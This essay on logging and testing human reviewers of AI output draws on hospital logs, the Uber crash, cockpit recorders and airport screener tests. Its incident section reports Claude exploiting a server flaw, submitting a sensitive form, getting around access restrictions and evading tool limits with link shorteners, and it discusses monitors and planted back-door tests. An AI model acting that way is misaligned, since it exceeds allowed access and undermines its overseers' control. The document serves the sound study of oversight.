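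| What else the records show | Whom it mainly points to |
|---|---|
| The software assigned all 12 cases, each due within 30 minutes | The employer |
| The reviewer opened all 12 at once to finish the shift early | The reviewer |
| The reviewer had told a manager a week earlier that 12 was too many | The employer, which knew about the risk |
| The employer had halved the team a month earlier | The managers who made that decision |
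| The reviewer had one case in the active window and was watching a film | The reviewer, and whoever should have checked |

In every row the reviewer had the same 12 cases open, so the number alone can't establish whether anyone was at fault. Investigators also need to know who set the workload and what managers knew. Staffing records can show who set it if they include the date of each change. The NTSB, for example, established when Uber moved to one operator. Finding out what managers knew may depend on emails and complaints that no review tool stores.

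The employer usually controls all of these records, and could release the reviewer's log after an accident while withholding the staffing plan. Reviewers would be better protected if the rules for opening a sealed log required the employer to produce staffing and assignment data for the same period. Otherwise, a detailed oversight record could make it easier to blame the reviewer, who has the least control over the working conditions.

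### Hindsight bias and ordinary shifts

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once we know it happened. A related error is to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

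The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. He was partly right, since researchers had known for decades that people monitor reliable automation badly. But the statement also lists details that look ominous mainly because of how the trip ended. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, without incident. If the trip had ended safely, probably nobody would have watched the video.

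A detailed log makes this problem worse because it contains more details that can look like warnings. An investigator who knows that a reviewer approved a fatal error will notice the phone call two minutes earlier, the nine open cases and the 40-second latency, even though most approvals that day may have had similar details.

The remedy is to compare the incident with ordinary shifts. In these invented examples, an operator looks away for 34% of a trip that ends in a crash, and investigators check a random sample of other trips:

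| Same operator, other trips | Other operators | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Something was different about this trip |
| 34% | 5% | The operator had a habit that supervisors missed |
| 34% | 34% | The job, its rules or its supervision had failed generally |

The last row doesn't make looking away safe. It means that replacing one operator would leave the risk almost unchanged.

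The comparison trips have to be similar to the one under investigation. Comparing a Sunday night shift with weekday mornings would mix the effects of attention with those of traffic. The trial of open records had a similar problem until the researchers separated busy emergency departments from quiet clinics. The investigators should also choose the sample before looking at the results, because anyone who searches the shifts for a match will find one.

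Investigators can reduce hindsight bias further by hiding the outcome. They could give other experienced reviewers ten cases, including the one that led to the accident, and ask them to judge the quality of each review from the log and the file. If they can't pick out the accident case, the original reviewer's conduct was probably typical. This works only if the organisation still has the ordinary cases, so deleting them early to protect privacy also removes a reviewer's best defence.

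### What pilots accept and what they refuse

Pilots are recorded more closely than most reviewers, and they accepted it partly because the law limits how the recordings can be used. Airliners carry cockpit voice recorders, but US law forbids the NTSB to publish the audio, though it may release a written transcript of the relevant parts. In a lawsuit, a court can allow access to the recording only if the transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, and must then keep the audio confidential. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, may not use a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

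Safety reports have separate protection. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify.

Those exceptions would have excluded Vasquez's conduct, but a similar system could have helped Uber earlier. The company encouraged operators to report their own violations, but under its written policy it could fire them for using a phone at the wheel. An operator struggling to stay alert therefore had good reason to say nothing. Reviewers of AI output would be more likely to admit approving a batch without reading it if they could do so without being fired.

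Pilots and investigators disagree about cockpit video. The NTSB has recommended cameras in airliner cockpits since 2000, because voice and data recorders may not show which pilot moved a switch or what a screen displayed. US pilots' unions reply that investigators already have enough information, that video would invade pilots' privacy, and that someone could leak or misuse it despite the legal safeguards. They would rather spend the money on better data from existing systems. Supporters answer that US law already protects cockpit video as it does audio, and that designers can frame the picture to leave out seated pilots' heads and shoulders.

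The dispute resumed after the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025. India's preliminary report said that both fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. A camera might have shown who moved the switches.

Cropping pilots' heads out of cockpit video would preserve that evidence but lose the kind that mattered most in Tempe, the direction of the operator's gaze. For reviewers of AI output, a screen recording resembles the cropped cockpit view. It shows which file was open and what the reviewer clicked, but without a camera on the reviewer's face, it leaves their attention uncertain. That seems a reasonable compromise for office work, where a seeded-error test can check attention less intrusively.

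Recordings also have to be protected from deletion. Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 landed safely in January 2024 after a panel blew out, but investigators lost the cockpit audio because the recorder kept running and overwrote it. The loss prompted an FAA safety alert on preserving recordings, described in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026). A 2024 US law also requires airliners to carry recorders that hold 25 hours of audio, rather than two, by 2030. Software that deletes reviewers' timing data on a schedule should likewise stop deleting the relevant logs as soon as an incident is reported.

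### What AI incident reports ask about people

Rules for reporting AI incidents mainly cover the system and the harm. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to report a serious incident, generally within 15 days, and then investigate the incident and the system. The Act's article on incident reporting doesn't mention the reviewer's workload, though a thorough investigation could include it.

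California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe what happened in plain terms, and state whether it involved their internal use of a model. They could do all of this without saying whether anyone was supervising the system.

US regulators ask slightly more about automated cars. The federal crash report form has a field for the type of driver or operator, which distinguishes a test operator in the car from a remote operator or an empty driver's seat. For the Tempe crash, it would have recorded that an operator was present, but not that Uber's test cars used to carry two.

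In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan similarly recommend that investigators obtain an agent's activity logs, documentation about the system and details of the tools it used. These would help explain why the agent acted as it did, but investigators would need a separate record to explain why a person approved the action.

Companies' voluntary reports can go further than the rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts its cases into four categories:

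- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

All four describe what the model did but not the working conditions of the people responsible for supervising it, such as how many sessions they had running or whether they saw the action before it happened. Anthropic gives less detail than usual about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems, but that reason wouldn't apply to details of its own staffing.

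An earlier report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows why the question matters even when nobody is approving each action. It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. That case dated from January 2026 and was found only in August, so its record, like Uber's videos, existed for months before anyone examined it.

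Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Reading those at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. The automated search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, because a search that finds only three-quarters of such incidents would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding all four.

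Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Someone who receives three alerts a week may give each one proper attention, but someone who receives 300 a day may start dismissing them, as hospital doctors often do with pop-ups. If an incident report gave the number of alerts and how long the person took to respond to each one, outsiders could judge whether anyone was in a position to act.

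## The cases compared: what an oversight record should hold, field by field

An investigator can judge whether a person could have caught an AI system's error only if the software stored the relevant details at the time. The nine fields below cover most of the working conditions that mattered in the hospital studies, at Cigna and in the other cases. None of the laws discussed above requires all nine. The choice of fields and the ratings are inferences from research that mostly studied clinicians rather than reviewers of AI output. "Support" means evidence that the field helps show how good a review was.

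| Field | What it shows | Support | How it misleads | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time shown and time decided | The longest the review can have taken | Good for finding impossible speeds, weak otherwise | A long time may be an absence or deliberate waiting | High, because it times every decision |
| Cases open | How many cases competed for attention | Weak: the open-records trial found no effect but could have missed one | A busy department can produce both open cases and errors | Low |
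| Queue length and age | The demands on the reviewer | Indirect, mainly from patent examiners | Rushed approvals keep the queue short | Low |
| Batch size | How many cases one action decided | Certain as a fact, untested as a predictor of errors | A large batch may apply a rule that someone checked properly | Low |
| Evidence opened | Which documents the reviewer could have read in the tool | Good for what the reviewer left unopened, weak for what they read | The reviewer may know the case or use another program | Medium |
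| Switches and logged interruptions | Breaks in the review | Fair for interruptions, weak for switches | The log counts planned switches and omits most spoken interruptions | High if reviewers have to explain gaps |
| Time into shift | Possible fatigue | Mixed: airport screeners got worse only at a fast pace | The pace may matter more than the hours | Medium, because it reveals breaks |
| Repeat exposure to the same item | Possible habit or recognition | Fair, from alerts in hospitals and primary care clinics | Dismissing a repeat is often correct | Low |
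| Software version | What the screen showed and how the log counted | Needed to compare one month with another | Settings can change within a version | Very low |

Some of these fields are worth keeping even if they never predict an error. For example, records of batch size and of the evidence reviewers opened would have settled much of the argument over Cigna's average review time of 1.2 seconds.

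### Queues and repeats

Queue length matters because it measures demand independently of what the reviewer does. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple condition for proper review:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of cases that need review in a given period, *L* is the time one proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If 120 cases need five minutes each, they take ten hours, so one reviewer with seven hours can't review them all properly.

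The same paper cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. A promotion changes more than the hours, but one would expect the extra experience to improve the work.

The case for recording repeats has more direct support. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient in the same year. Each additional reminder per visit lowered acceptance by 30%. Lower acceptance doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, though, because a repeated reminder often contains nothing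 new for the clinician.

The number of patients or visits per year was not clearly associated with acceptance. That is weak evidence against an effect of workload, because an annual total can't show which days were overloaded. Ancker and colleagues devised their own measures because no validated ones existed for EHR data.

### Raw events or a finished score

An organisation could combine these fields into one workload score and store only that. Hospitals already use combined scores. *Association Between Proficiency and Efficiency in Electronic Health Records Among Pediatricians* describes a monthly score from 0 to 10 for how fully each clinician uses and personalises the EHR.

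A manager can read a score at a glance, and a weekly score exposes less of a reviewer's day than a list of every click. A standard calculation, such as time per eight hours of scheduled patient time, also makes it possible to compare people. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* used this calculation for physicians in a practice network across three US states.

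A score can also predict something useful. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* links a measure calculated from electronic health records to whether clinicians started patients on statins as guidelines recommend. The association doesn't establish that the measure, despite its name, captures mental effort.

The main problem with a score is that it can give the same number to situations that need different remedies. Suppose a score adds one point for each open case and one for each interruption. A reviewer with eight open cases and one interruption scores 9 and needs fewer cases, but a reviewer with one open case and eight interruptions also scores 9 and needs fewer interruptions. The formula also gives open cases and interruptions equal weight, though nobody has shown that they are equally harmful.

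Raw events are therefore more useful to store than a finished score, since an analyst can always calculate a new score from them. This is a judgement, not an experimental finding. A finished score is still a sensible summary for managers if the organisation keeps the formula with it, and the organisation can keep the score even when privacy rules require it to delete the events.

Rule and colleagues point out that EHR logs mix users' actions with the software's own, such as a server's response to a request for data. An oversight record should label each event as one or the other, or an automatic page refresh could look like a reviewer opening a document. Corrections should not overwrite earlier entries. The system in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) adds each correction as a new event that refers to the original. The log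 should also identify the version of the AI system that produced each output. The compliance tool built by Driouich and colleagues flags logs that omit it.

### The rival proposal: test the reviewers and leave their conditions alone

There is a strong case for recording none of these conditions. They matter only if they change how many errors reviewers catch, and an organisation can measure that directly by planting errors, without timing reviewers' pauses.

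Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a test of this kind for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and report the share that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. Their paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, notes that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose known results are hidden from staff. The team found no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested people doing a different job, approving an agent's actions one by one.

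Pistillo and colleagues would also measure time, but for the whole response rather than for each reviewer. In one OpenAI incident they describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A record that ended when the review began would make the response look much faster than it was.

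### How airports test their screeners

Airports have the longest experience of seeded-error tests. Their software, called threat image projection, works like this:

1. The software chooses a small share of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%, and adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of the bag.
2. The screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item.
3. The software immediately tells the screener whether the item was fictional.
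4. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.
5. The software records whether the screener caught or missed the fictional item.

GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Congress's audit office, explains that American airports must check screeners' results monthly and retrain anyone who scores below a secret target.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

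The fictional threats were easier to find, however. Screeners found 79% of the real items, while their average score on fictional ones rose to around 90% during the study. The tests can still be used to rank screeners or track changes, but a screener who catches 90% of the fictional threats may catch a smaller share of real ones.

They also require many tests per person. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8. The effect of adding tests follows a standard formula:

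new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling the number of tests from 100 to 200 raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the differences between them shrank and the airport needed more tests to tell them apart. Over the whole study, a reliability of 0.8 required an average of 214 tests per half-year, and 0.9 required 481.

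This means the method suits fast work much better. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer who decides 300 cases a day would complete 100 tests in about 12 working days. A reviewer who decides 20 complex cases a day would need about 172 days.

### The limits of planted errors

Some planted errors look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that professional screeners judged 34% of a sample of test images to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. Screeners may therefore learn to spot the software's mistakes instead of weapons. They can also learn to recognise images they have seen before.

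A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so a test of reviewers also needs correct cases and a count of how many they wrongly reject. The European airport's software couldn't distinguish false alarms from bags that screeners stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

Planting errors changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added extra trials with known targets. In a further experiment, the extra trials mainly helped people find the kind of target those trials contained. An insurer that plants only wrong diagnosis codes might make its reviewers better at finding those without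 helping them find forged documents.

The AI system's own mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. A reviewer who misses 30% of the system's errors and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3. Results from the planted errors alone would make this reviewer look much better at catching the system's errors than they are.

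Test results can also get lost. GAO found that in every year it examined, airports failed to send some results to the national database because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads.

### What each approach can reveal

A seeded-error test can identify a reviewer who has plenty of time and still misses errors, which no record of working conditions can do. But the test can't show what happened in a particular real decision, because it only covers planted cases. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the organisation also needs to know what else changed to explain the drop.

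*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) is the best example of combining time on task with pace. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. The analysis linked more than 6,000 planted threats to how long each screener had been working and how many images they had examined per minute. Detection fell over a session only when the pace was high. One printed coefficient implies the opposite, apparently because of a sign error, but Buser cites an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern.

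The study also supports the rival proposal. The recorded conditions together explained only 1.8% of the variation in whether a screener caught a planted threat, while differences between screeners explained 9.9%. Both figures are low partly because a single hit or miss depends heavily on chance. The screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the study included few of the conditions most likely to cause harm.

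*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking measures such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour, dwell time, overrides and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeded that limit, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

Planted errors also can't cover the kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking defects that people find after a review, along with their severity and how long they took to surface. This method uses real errors, but the results may come months too late to help.

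### An example record

In this invented case, an AI system advises a bank to refuse a small-business loan because the applicant missed a repayment in May. Reviewer R27 confirms the refusal. The software stores these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:31:00 | Application 5512 appears with the advice to refuse |
| 15:31:20 | R27 opens the AI system's summary |
| 15:32:05 | A chat message from a colleague appears |
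| 15:32:10 | R27 opens application 5498 |
| 15:36:10 | R27 returns to application 5512 |
| 15:36:40 | R27 opens page 1 of the six-page bank statement |
| 15:36:55 | R27 confirms the refusal |

It also stores the conditions at the moment of the decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases open | 4, with the time of the last action in each |
| Queue | 38 waiting, the oldest for three hours, all due that day |
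| Batch size | 1 |
| Evidence opened | AI summary; page 1 of the bank statement |
| Switches and interruptions | 2 switches; 1 chat message |
| Time into shift | 6 hours 50 minutes, with 40 minutes since the last break |
| Repeat exposure | 22nd case that week with the same reason for refusal; first view of this application |
| Software version | AI model 4.2; review screen 7.1; log format 3 |

The applicant complains. The May repayment had come from a different account, as page 4 of the statement shows.

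The investigator can calculate that the application was on the list of open cases for 5 minutes 55 seconds but in the active window for only 1 minute 55 seconds. R27 decided it individually and had the statement open for 15 seconds. R27 didn't open page 4, which showed the error, in the review tool.

The investigator can't tell whether R27 read page 1 or whether R27 saw the rest of the statement in another program. R27 left the application five seconds after the message appeared, but may have been about to leave anyway. The number of open cases means little without figures for R27's ordinary decisions.

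The queue suggests an impossible workload but isn't enough to establish one. If a careful review takes five minutes, the 38 cases would need 190 minutes, and if the shift was eight hours, 70 minutes were left. The investigator would still have to find out whether other reviewers shared the queue and who set the deadline.

A random sample of other refusals would show whether stopping at page 1 was unusual for R27, or for the bank's reviewers in general. Planting similar repayment errors would show how often the reviewers miss them, but not whether a longer review would have prevented this applicant's refusal.

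### A validation study

An organisation should test these fields on its own reviewers before relying on them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The design below is a proposal that combines methods from hospitals and airports, and it has not itself had a trial:

1. Experienced reviewers examine a set of closed cases with as much time as they need. They agree on the right answers, and the organisation records how long a careful review takes.
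2. Staff make copies of these cases. Some contain planted errors, some contain mistakes the AI system really made, and the rest are correct.
3. The software mixes the copies into reviewers' normal work and blocks any decision on them from taking effect.
4. For each half-shift, the software randomly lets a reviewer have up to two or up to six cases open, and records how many they actually open.
5. Observers watch a sample of reviews, so that analysts can check the logged times case by case.
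6. Analysts fix their formulas before they see the results, then test them on later weeks and on different reviewers.

The main outcomes are the share of errors missed and the share of correct cases wrongly rejected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the study needs about 300 planted errors in each condition. With 40 reviewers, that is 15 per person, or three a day for a working week. The organisation should plan for more, because repeated tests of the same person aren't fully independent and reviewers allowed six open cases may rarely open that many.

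The study must not endanger real applicants or patients, so it should give reviewers heavier loads than normal only in sessions made up entirely of copies.

The organisation should keep a field if it helps to predict missed errors in new data, or if it establishes a basic fact such as which documents the reviewer opened. *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata* proposes judging such measures by whether they are feasible, desirable and viable. By that standard, asking reviewers to explain their pauses needs much stronger results than counting open cases does, because it intrudes more.

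A major update to the AI system is a good reason to repeat the study. Buser describes a laboratory experiment in which 71 professional screeners missed more threats when one in eight images contained a threat than when half did. Reviewers of a more accurate AI system have fewer errors to find, so they may miss a larger share of them.
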